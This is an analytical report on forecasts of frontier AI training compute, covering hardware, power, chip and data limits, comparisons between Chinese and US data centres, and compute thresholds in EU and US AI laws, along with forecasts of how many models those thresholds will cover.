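Larger batches would reduce the number of training steps, but only up to a point. Each batch is used to estimate how the parameters should change, and once that estimate is fairly accurate, adding more text improves it very little, so the extra computing is mostly wasted. Epoch AI thinks the useful batch size may grow with the model, which would allow larger training runs. Linking more GPUs directly would also help. The study assumed servers of eight GPUs, while Nvidia now sells racks of 72.

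Allowing for these uncertainties, Epoch AI puts the latency wall between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. Even if the largest run grew fivefold a year from 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in December 2026, it would not reach the lower figure until mid-2030. Chips that use less energy per operation would not raise this limit unless they also shortened the delays.

### A 2024 forecast for 2030

The same study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow in 2030.

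| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Supply available to one run |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2–45 gigawatts across several US sites |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20–400 million H100-equivalents |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | two to nine months of training |
| All four together | about 2 × 10^29 | |

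The combined estimate is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which is the level that fourfold growth would reach. In the study's projections, power runs short first, followed by chips. The estimate covers what would be technically possible and leaves open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

The estimated limit from data has the widest range. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. Since developers usually increase model size and data together, 30 times the data allows about 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video could triple the usable data, though Epoch AI was unsure how much they would improve a model's reasoning. Developers can also use models to generate training data, which works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics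 and coding. Epoch AI estimated that generating this data would take about as much compute as training on it. It left synthetic data out of its upper limit, which may therefore be too low.

As of late 2026, the forecast for training compute still looks achievable. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 in July 2025, requires only threefold growth a year. Single sites are also on schedule, since the study projected campuses of 1–5 gigawatts by 2030 and the largest has already passed one gigawatt.

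Chip supply is ahead of what the forecast needed. The study calculated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so the world would need about 100 million if one developer could obtain a fifth of them. Companies had bought a total of 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027. Efficiency has also improved faster than the study assumed. The largest sites have recently gained about 43% a year, while the study assumed 28% a year from better chips, plus a single doubling from the switch to FP8.

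The study's central assumption, that one run could use 26% of the world's computing, was probably too high. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a run on all its chips would have used about half the assumed share. Epoch AI now thinks most AI compute does not go to frontier AI, so developers could buy a larger share if they outbid other users. The study's central estimate for chips was 9 × 10^29 FLOP. At half the assumed share, this falls to about 4 × 10^29, still above the overall forecast. At 1%, the share in the 200,000-chip example above, it falls to 3.5 × 10^28.

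Power is also less certain to run short before chips. Developers can get around the grid quickly by installing their own turbines, although this practice is contested. There is no comparable fix for the shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

### Huawei's Horinger data centre

In China, chips are already the tighter limit. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

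| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 compared with Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 times |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 times |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2,100 W | 850 W | 0.4 times |

Colossus 2 therefore has 5.6 times the power and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each watt. At 40% growth a year, the efficiency gap equals a little under three years of progress. The estimates are indirect. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI estimated Horinger's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, checked it against the site's substation and backup generators, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Epoch AI's total was about 113,000 chips, nearly all of them Huawei's Ascend 910C.

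Matching Colossus 2 with the same mix would take about 1.6 million chips and 2.3 gigawatts. The electricity would be easy to find. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that Inner Mongolia has 117 gigawatts of wind power and about 130 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants. The 2.3 gigawatts would be about 1% of that total. In Ulanqab, another data-centre hub in the region, electricity costs about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price in Beijing. Chinese builders typically finish a data centre in 12–18 months, compared with 18–24 in the United States.

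The chips are much harder to obtain because the United States restricts exports of Nvidia's best processors and Chinese factories cannot make enough to replace them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as saying the company cannot meet demand even within China.

Limited memory supply accounts for much of Huawei's projected shortfall in computing output. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and, as Chinese production grows, 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, because Huawei has to keep using 5–7-nanometre-class processes. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing output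 in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei's memory relative to Nvidia's would thus grow about 6.6-fold, but its relative computing output would only about double, and older manufacturing processes would account for more of the shortfall.

Horinger's expansion, planned for early 2028, shows the same difficulty. A new building with Ascend 950 chips should add the equivalent of 37,000 H100s and draw 135 megawatts, or about 3,600 watts per H100-equivalent, which is more than the site's present average. The comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out the new chips' faster 4-bit mode. Cheap electricity makes such chips affordable to run, but Huawei would still need far more of them to match the largest American sites.

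## Forecasts that build in a physical ceiling, and how far it moves them

Forecasters who extend a chip trend for decades have to decide where it stops. Some assume that progress slows gradually as it approaches a maximum, while others assume that it continues at the same rate until it reaches a limit. How much the ceiling changes a forecast of training compute depends on how far away it is and how long spending can keep growing.

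### Cotra's price ceiling

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report, often called *Biological Anchors*, that estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. Cotra first estimated how much training compute this would take, mostly by comparison with the human brain. Cotra then calculated how much compute a developer could afford each year by multiplying the money spent, the operations bought per dollar and a factor for better algorithms. Each grows at a constant rate at first and later levels off.

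According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, and level off after about six orders of magnitude, half as many as computing had gained in the previous 60 years. In the model, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025 and can never buy more than 10^24. Reaching that ceiling would take 53 years if growth stayed at 32% a year. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, when chips would be only about halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. The median date therefore depended much more on the growth rate than on the ceiling.

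Cotra also sketched how operations per dollar could rise about 144-fold in roughly 20 years:

- more efficient transistors: 3×
- chips designed for deep learning, including shorter number formats: 6×
- chip makers spreading their research costs over more years: 2×
- buyers using each chip for longer: 2×
- economies of scale and further optimisation: 2×

Transistors account for only 22% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The last three items together give an eightfold gain, which comes from chips getting cheaper as designs change less often. A slowdown would therefore partly offset itself, because a chip that stays competitive for eight years instead of four costs half as much per year.

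*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecast with what happened. Cotra was fairly close on spending and on operations per dollar, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated that they improve threefold a year. Over five years, the assumed price trend gives a 4-fold gain in operations per dollar, while the measured trend of 37–49% a year gives a 4.8- to 7.3-fold gain. The error on algorithms compounds to a factor of about 65 over those five years.

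The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. The essay replies that a forecast can reasonably depend on a background assumption and still produce useful results. That reply is fair for forecasts of the next decade or so, but five years of data cannot test a ceiling half a century away.

Slower trends can move such a forecast by decades. In a 2022 forecasting tournament called the XPT, superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, forecast some of the same quantities. Their median forecasts implied that operations per dollar would double every 4.1 years. They also expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, and that cost to double every 8.4 years. Cotra had assumed $1 billion in 2025 and a doubling about every two years. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*,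 the superforecasters' answers move the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090.

Most of the gap in compute comes from spending. Extended to 2050, the two sets of assumptions differ by a factor of about seven in operations per dollar and by a factor of more than a thousand in spending, even though Cotra caps spending at 1% of the largest country's economic output. As a rough check, Grok 4's estimated training compute cost about $300 million in hardware use in 2025, at the 1.7 × 10^18 operations per dollar in the opening example. That is under a third of Cotra's figure but about eight times the superforecasters'.

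### Epoch AI's model of a single GPU

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, forecasts how fast one GPU can become. The data cover 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features account for 95% of the variation in their speed: the number of cores, which calculate in parallel, and the process size, the length in the name of the manufacturing node. The fitted equation is:

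log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size in nanometres)

The number of cores grew by about 29% a year and process size shrank by about 14% a year. Together these changes raise speed by 34% a year, with cores accounting for four-fifths of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This split understates the role of shrinking, since smaller transistors allow more cores to fit.

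The model then stops each trend at a limit. Process size cannot fall much below 0.7 nanometres, the width of the thinnest fin in a laboratory transistor and not far above the size of a silicon atom. Since heat or tunnelling might stop progress earlier, Epoch AI drew the limit at random from a range that lies mostly below 3 nanometres. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors. The lowest count in the data was 600,000 per core, and the model's limit is typically a little over a million.

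In the median of 1,000 simulations, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Speed then stays flat at 10^14 to 10^15 FP32 operations per second. These figures exclude tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training.

Chips released since then have reached the bottom of that range. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 0.67 × 10^14 on this measure, the B200 at up to 0.8 × 10^14 and the RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, at about 1.05 × 10^14. The gain from the H100 to the B200 was small because Nvidia was focusing on tensor cores, not because of an early plateau. With tensor cores, the B200 performs 2.25 × 10^15 FP16 operations per second and Rubin 4 × 10^15, both above the top of the predicted range. The FP32 forecast may still prove correct, but it is of little use for predicting training performance, because training mostly uses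 tensor cores and lower-precision numbers.

The predicted date has a weaker basis than the predicted speed, because the model treats node names as transistor sizes. Epoch AI justified this by showing that the two had moved together in the past, but node names have since shrunk faster than transistors. Imec's roadmap has a "0.3-nanometre" node in 2038, which is below the model's hard floor, yet the gates on those chips would still be 39 nanometres apart. So 2030 is roughly when the names reach atomic size, while the transistors remain much larger and are already shrinking slowly.

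The model also leaves out stacked chips and assumes that shrinking continues at its historical pace until it stops. Fitting its trend to typical GPUs instead of the fastest ones moves the final limit from 2033 to 2039 and raises the plateau to between 3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15.

At the plateau, a GPU would perform 10^22 to 10^23 operations over three years of use. At $10,000 per GPU, a dollar would buy 10^18 to 10^19 operations, five to six orders of magnitude below Cotra's maximum. Epoch AI mistakenly reports the total for a whole GPU as operations per dollar.

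### Ceilings derived from energy

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, limits both the efficiency of chips and the total amount of computing in the world. The total limit comes from heat. The model allows computers to use 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth, about 5 × 10^22 joules a year, and multiplies this by Ho and colleagues' estimate of the most operations a CMOS chip could perform per joule:

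5 × 10^22 J/year × 4 × 10^15 FLOP/J ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP/year

As the world's computing stock Q approaches this ceiling C, part of it becomes unusable:

usable compute = Q / (1 + Q/C)

The loss is only 9% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at the ceiling. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10^29 operations a year at peak FP16 speed, so the ceiling is more than 300 million times higher. Even if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take 21 years to reach the ceiling. Computers would then need roughly 90 times as much energy as people use today for all purposes. Supplies of power and chips would slow growth long before this ceiling did.

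The limit on price-performance has an effect much sooner, because *GATE* slows progress in proportion to the distance already covered:

growth rate = unconstrained rate × (orders of magnitude left / orders of magnitude at the start)

Growth falls to half its unconstrained rate at the halfway point to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. More spending on chip research can raise the unconstrained rate and offset some of the slowdown. Any slowdown also takes time to reach the installed stock, because new chip designs improve only new purchases, unlike better algorithms, which improve the output of every chip already in use.

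In 2025, Forethought estimated how much room for growth is left in each of three sources of "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations.

| Source | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | 2 with present transistors, about 6 near the Landauer limit | Operations per joule |
| Chip production | 5 with energy captured on Earth, 14 with all of the Sun's output | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power captures 3,000 times as much energy as the economy does now |
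| Software | about 12 (range 9 to 15) | Comparison with how much computing a human brain does while learning |

With present transistors and energy captured on Earth, chip technology accounts for only 2 of the 19 orders of magnitude. A hard limit on transistors would therefore leave most of the estimated room for growth. These figures measure the distance to a limit, but not how fast anyone could cover it.

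The software estimate is the least certain. Forethought put human learning over a lifetime at 10^24 operations and assumed that GPT-6 would use 10^29, a gap of five orders of magnitude. It then added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution did not produce the best possible learning algorithm. The GPT-6 assumption was too high, since all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need more than two years to perform 10^29 operations at 40% of their peak FP8 speed. If the true figure was ten times lower, the software estimate falls by one order of magnitude. The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude added for better data and algorithms rest on judgement.

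### Is hardware progress about to end?

A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk argued that hardware would soon slow AI progress. It predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by about 2030, partly because heat would start to switch very small ones at random and partly because light cannot print much finer patterns. It described memory bandwidth as a more immediate limit, since bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. The essay calculated that if developers accepted at most a doubling of the time a run spends moving data, training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. In that scenario, a model deserving the name GPT-5 would arrive in 2040.

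Training compute passed that limit within about two years. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used an estimated 25 times as much as GPT-4. The calculation assumes that memory bandwidth grows only as the technology improves, but a developer who buys more chips also gets more memory, and more bandwidth to it, because each chip has its own connection. Better programs also reuse data already on the chip, and Asterisk suggested that they might raise the limit tenfold or more.

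In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argues that the need to move data between memory and processor constrains progress. Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the cloud company Together AI, responds that developers still waste much of the performance available to them. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's view that designing software and hardware together can bring another tenfold improvement.

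Better use of existing chips can supply only part of that. A pretraining run at 40% of peak speed could become at most 2.5 times as fast, equal to about seven months of growth at the fivefold rate. Reinforcement learning runs at 20% of peak or less, so it has room to become at least five times as fast. The rest would have to come from shorter number formats or new designs, and developers can use each of these gains only once.

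Optimists also point to the higher transistor density that manufacturers could get by stacking circuits. Epoch AI cites a 2021 analysis that put the achievable increase at 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well manufacturers can stack them. That would make room for many more arithmetic circuits on each chip, but it would help training only if chip designers could remove the extra heat and developers could supply the power.

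The two sides are partly answering different questions. Dettmers is concerned with what one chip can do, and a developer can get around that limit for as long as its budget grows. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calculates what happens when a developer can't do this and has the same supply of power every year. The total computing it has done grows 90-fold in ten years if efficiency doubles every two years, but only 11-fold if efficiency doesn't improve.

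Lu then uses a typical scaling law, in which a language model's excess error (the part that more training could remove) is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.063. The 90-fold increase cuts this error by 25% and the 11-fold increase by 14%. Lu concludes that continued progress requires repeated doublings of efficiency. This follows if budgets are fixed, but the growth in compute since 2020 came mainly from larger budgets.

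### Five years ahead

The table extends the earlier five-year comparison to partial slowdowns, again starting with spending growing 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. On the fivefold trend, the run reaches 3,125 times its starting size in year five. The last column shows how much later it reaches that size in each case.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Delay |
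|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 5× | 3,125× | none |
| Price-performance slows to 1.16× a year | 4.06× | 1,100× | 9 months |
| Price-performance frozen | 3.5× | 525× | 1.4 years |
| Spending slows to 1.2× a year, chips on trend | 1.79× | 18× | 8.8 years |
| Spending slows to 1.2× a year, price-performance frozen | 1.2× | 2.5× | 39 years |

Freezing price-performance makes the training run about six times smaller than the trend implies. Slowing the growth of spending makes it about 170 times smaller, even if chips improve at the normal rate.

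The 1.4-year delay assumes that spending keeps growing 3.5-fold a year until the run catches up. If spending growth slows to 1.2-fold a year at the end of year five, making up the missing factor of six takes almost ten years. The factor of six is therefore more dependable than the delay.

A real slowdown would also be milder than a complete freeze. If developers responded by using each chip for eight years instead of four, a dollar of hardware would buy twice as many operations. Growth over the five years would then be about 1,050-fold and the delay about ten months, provided the chips lasted that long and electricity stayed cheap.

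A delay in compute can lead to a longer delay in AI capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an agent completes half the time. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, compute raises it by allowing larger training runs and more experiments that lead to better algorithms. Its growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

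Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. The slowdown moves the projected arrival of agents that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delays agents that succeed 80% of the time by seven years. The calculation assumes that operations per dollar keep improving at their past rate, so the whole delay comes from slower spending growth. If instead operations per dollar stopped improving while spending stayed on trend, the growth rate of compute would fall by 22%, and the time horizon would double every nine months instead of every seven.

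The evidence for a steady link between compute and time horizon comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the gains level off slightly for the largest models. The forecasting model also assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, always limits progress in algorithms. It therefore leaves out any speedup from AI systems doing the research themselves, which would shorten the delays.

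### Ten and fifteen years ahead

Spending on a training run cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for ten years. The hardware cost of Grok 4's training was $300 million, and ten years of such growth would raise that to about $80 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output. Five years would raise it to about $160 billion, which is enormous but conceivable, since investment in AI chips and data centres is already near $1 trillion a year.

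In the next table, spending therefore grows 3.5-fold a year for five years and 1.2-fold a year after that, reaching almost $1 trillion per run in year fifteen. This assumption is generous, since it puts spending well above Cotra's cap of 1% of the largest country's output. The third row applies the slowing formula from *GATE*, with an initial growth rate of 37% and a maximum improvement of 200-fold. That maximum is the estimate for energy efficiency, used here because nobody has a comparable physical limit for prices.

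| Price-performance | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 49% a year | 3,900× | 70,000× | 1,300,000× |
| Grows 37% a year | 2,500× | 30,000× | 370,000× |
| Starts at 37% and slows towards a 200-fold ceiling | 2,000× | 14,000× | 74,000× |
| Frozen | 525× | 1,300× | 3,300× |

The largest training run would be 5 times bigger under the 37% trend than under a complete freeze in price-performance after five years, 23 times bigger after ten, and 112 times bigger after fifteen. Under the freeze, the largest run would need another 17 years to reach the size that the 37% trend gives in year ten.

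Over longer periods, it also starts to matter whether growth slows gradually or continues unchanged until it hits the ceiling. In year five, the gradual slowdown makes the training run only a fifth smaller than it would be with steady 37% annual growth. By year fifteen, the run is four-fifths smaller, although chips have improved only 23-fold out of a possible 200-fold. A model that keeps growth at 37% until it reaches the same ceiling would show no effect in those fifteen years, because a 200-fold improvement takes almost 17 years at that rate.

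Hardware improvements account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute today. After year five in these scenarios, they account for between half and 69% of it on a logarithmic scale, except where hardware stops improving. The share rises almost entirely because spending grows more slowly; chips improve no faster than before.

Across all these cases, a halt in price-performance improvement reduces training compute by less than one order of magnitude in the first five years, and a sharp slowdown in spending reduces it more. The fivefold trend ends within ten years even if chips keep improving at their recent pace. None of the cases comes near Cotra's six orders of magnitude or the heat limit in *GATE* within fifteen years, so the exact position of those ceilings hardly affects a forecast for 2040. How fast chips improve before then changes the forecast by a factor of up to about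 400.

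## Compute thresholds in law and how many models they will cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. Most current and proposed laws use one of two thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union (EU) and 10^26 FLOP in the United States. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run takes about 17 months to grow from the lower threshold to the higher one. The first models known to exceed each threshold, GPT-4 and Grok 3 respectively, came out almost two years apart.

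### What the thresholds trigger

| Law or rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Bill in the US House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing | Bill in the US House |
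| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | Withdrawn in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 operations | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

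California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when releasing it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

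*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) also lists a frontier safety law in Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply the 10^26 threshold nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Most of the duties depend on the developer's size over the previous three years:

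- A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Organisations licensed by the government would also assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

The bill grew out of a broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft took many of its safety provisions from the state laws. The draft also included a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that ban could override all three state frontier laws.

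The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also restrict the states, but in November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws that protect the public more than the bill does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that the revision had not yet been released as bill text. California, New York and the bill all set the threshold at 10^26, so whether state laws are kept affects developers' duties more than the number of models covered.

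The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars instead of FLOP. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in FP16, or 1.2 × 10^26 in FP8. The two kinds of threshold are therefore close together today, but $100 million will buy more FLOP as chips get cheaper.

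Federal testing of AI models is currently voluntary for developers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November, would make such reviews mandatory for the models it covers.

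Earlier federal rules were stricter. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump withdrew it when he returned to office. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from January 2025, would have required a licence to send the parameters of the largest closed models to many countries. The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply.

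### Two forecasts of the number of models

In a forecast from April 2025, Kumar and Manning start with the total compute that they expect developers to use for training each year. They divide this total among models of different sizes, using the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, and count the models above each threshold. By the end of 2028 they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals). They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

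The paper forecasts a much steadier number of models for a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If the threshold covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Cheaper chips have little effect on this number, because they increase the compute used in the largest run and in competing runs together.

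Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from the largest run. Three of its six inputs determine the size of that run: hardware cost, computing speed per dollar and the run's length. Two more are the total number of models released each year and the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The last is the historical spread of training compute, with each model's compute expressed as a fraction of the largest run's. The forecasting model samples future training runs from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

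Epoch AI counts only "notable" models, which are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. The median scenario assumes that past trends continue, so training compute for the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The conservative scenario assumes that developers finish the computing clusters already under construction but then stop investing in larger ones. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

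| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Training all the models in the aggressive scenario would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while Epoch AI expected the world's AI data centres to have around 100. The median scenario would take about 50 gigawatts, or half of that capacity. Epoch AI had already lowered its investment assumptions in both scenarios because the first versions needed too much power.

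Epoch AI's median forecast for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 80 at the start of 2028 to 235 at the start of 2030. It would therefore be roughly 140 to 160 at the end of 2028, around the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement on rapid growth is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 above each of four high thresholds and missed by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. These tests only extrapolated the trend in training compute, so they did not check the separate assumptions about investment and hardware.

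### Which inputs change the count

To find out which inputs matter most, Epoch AI moved each one from a low value to a high value while holding the others constant, and measured the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. For investment and the two model counts, the low and high values came from the conservative and aggressive scenarios. For hardware and run length, they were the 10th and 90th percentiles. For the spread of compute, Epoch AI compared 2010 with 2017 because the spread differed greatly between those years.

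The number of models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run strongly affects how many models exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold at first, but matters little by 2030. In 2025 only the largest runs exceed the threshold, so the count depends on how many developers can train at close to the leader's scale. After 2028, the largest run is far above 10^26 FLOP in all three scenarios, and most models over the threshold use much less compute than the largest run.

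The spread of compute across models and the total number of models both strongly affect the count throughout. Basing the spread on an unusual year can change the count by up to a factor of two. The total number of models matters more over time, because 10^26 FLOP goes from a record in 2025 to average in 2030. Counting back from the 2030 figures in the table, the aggressive scenario has about three times as many models over 2025–2029 as the conservative one. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for roughly half of the nearly ninefold gap between 61 and 528.

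Investment has a smaller but still significant effect, while hardware and run length have very little. Epoch AI attributes the difference to how uncertain each input is. Its estimates for hardware and run length vary by a factor of 3 to 10, while it gives a factor of about 300 for investment in 2030. The 300 seems to be an error, since the range of $30 billion to $1 trillion is a factor of only about 33, but that is still much wider than the range for hardware.

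Investment and price-performance multiply each other in Epoch AI's model, so doubling either has the same effect on the largest run. Their relative importance therefore depends on the range Epoch AI considered plausible for each. Hardware matters less because Epoch AI assumes it will keep improving at close to the past rate. In the median case, price-performance grows 1.3-fold a year, with chip speed growing by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 and chip prices by 1.0 to 1.2. The tested range does not include a complete halt in hardware progress.

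A simplified example shows what a halt would do. Suppose the largest run in 2030 uses 10^30 FLOP, about what 4.6-fold annual growth from Grok 3 would produce, and the year's 162 notable models are spread evenly over the eight orders of magnitude below that, about 20 in each. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption for 2030 | New models above 10^26 | New models above 10^28 |
|---|---|---|
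| Median scenario | 81 | 41 |
| Price-performance frozen for five years | 69 | 29 |
| $30 billion of hardware instead of $200 billion | 64 | 24 |
| 68 models released instead of 162 | 34 | 17 |

Freezing price-performance makes every run 3.7 times smaller, but only models that would otherwise have used less than 3.7 times the threshold drop below it, and most of the others exceed 10^26 by much more. Releasing fewer models reduces the count by the same proportion at every threshold. If price-performance would otherwise grow 49% a year, the rate measured since 2023, freezing it would remove about 18 models above 10^26 instead of 12, close to the effect of the lower investment. These numbers are only illustrative because real training runs are not spread evenly, and relatively few are near the maximum.

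Hardware progress matters more for thresholds closer to the frontier. In the example, the freeze removes 14% of the models above 10^26 but 28% of those above 10^28. Epoch AI's scenarios also differ more at the higher threshold. The first model above 10^28 appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative. Epoch AI ran its sensitivity analysis only for 10^26, so the finding that hardware hardly matters should not be applied to thresholds near the largest current training run.

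The analysis also treats the inputs as independent, although developers might respond to a hardware slowdown by spending more. The median scenario partly accounts for this because Epoch AI calculated its investment trend by dividing growth in training compute by growth in price-performance and run length. If hardware had improved more slowly in the past, the same calculation would give faster growth in spending.

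### Known models compared with the forecasts

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It searched recent releases from companies with enough chips, the top scores on benchmarks and the most popular large models that anyone can download. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

From GPT-4's release to mid-2025, developers added about 14 models a year to the list. To reach the lower end of Kumar and Manning's interval, 103 models by the end of 2028, they would have to add 20 a year from then on. The upper end, 306, would require 78 a year, more than five times the earlier pace. The lower end looks easy to reach, since the number of large computing clusters has grown quickly.

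Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. When it used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are between 1 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an overestimate of that size would put their true compute at or below 10^25 FLOP, though Epoch AI based some of those figures on better information than benchmark scores.

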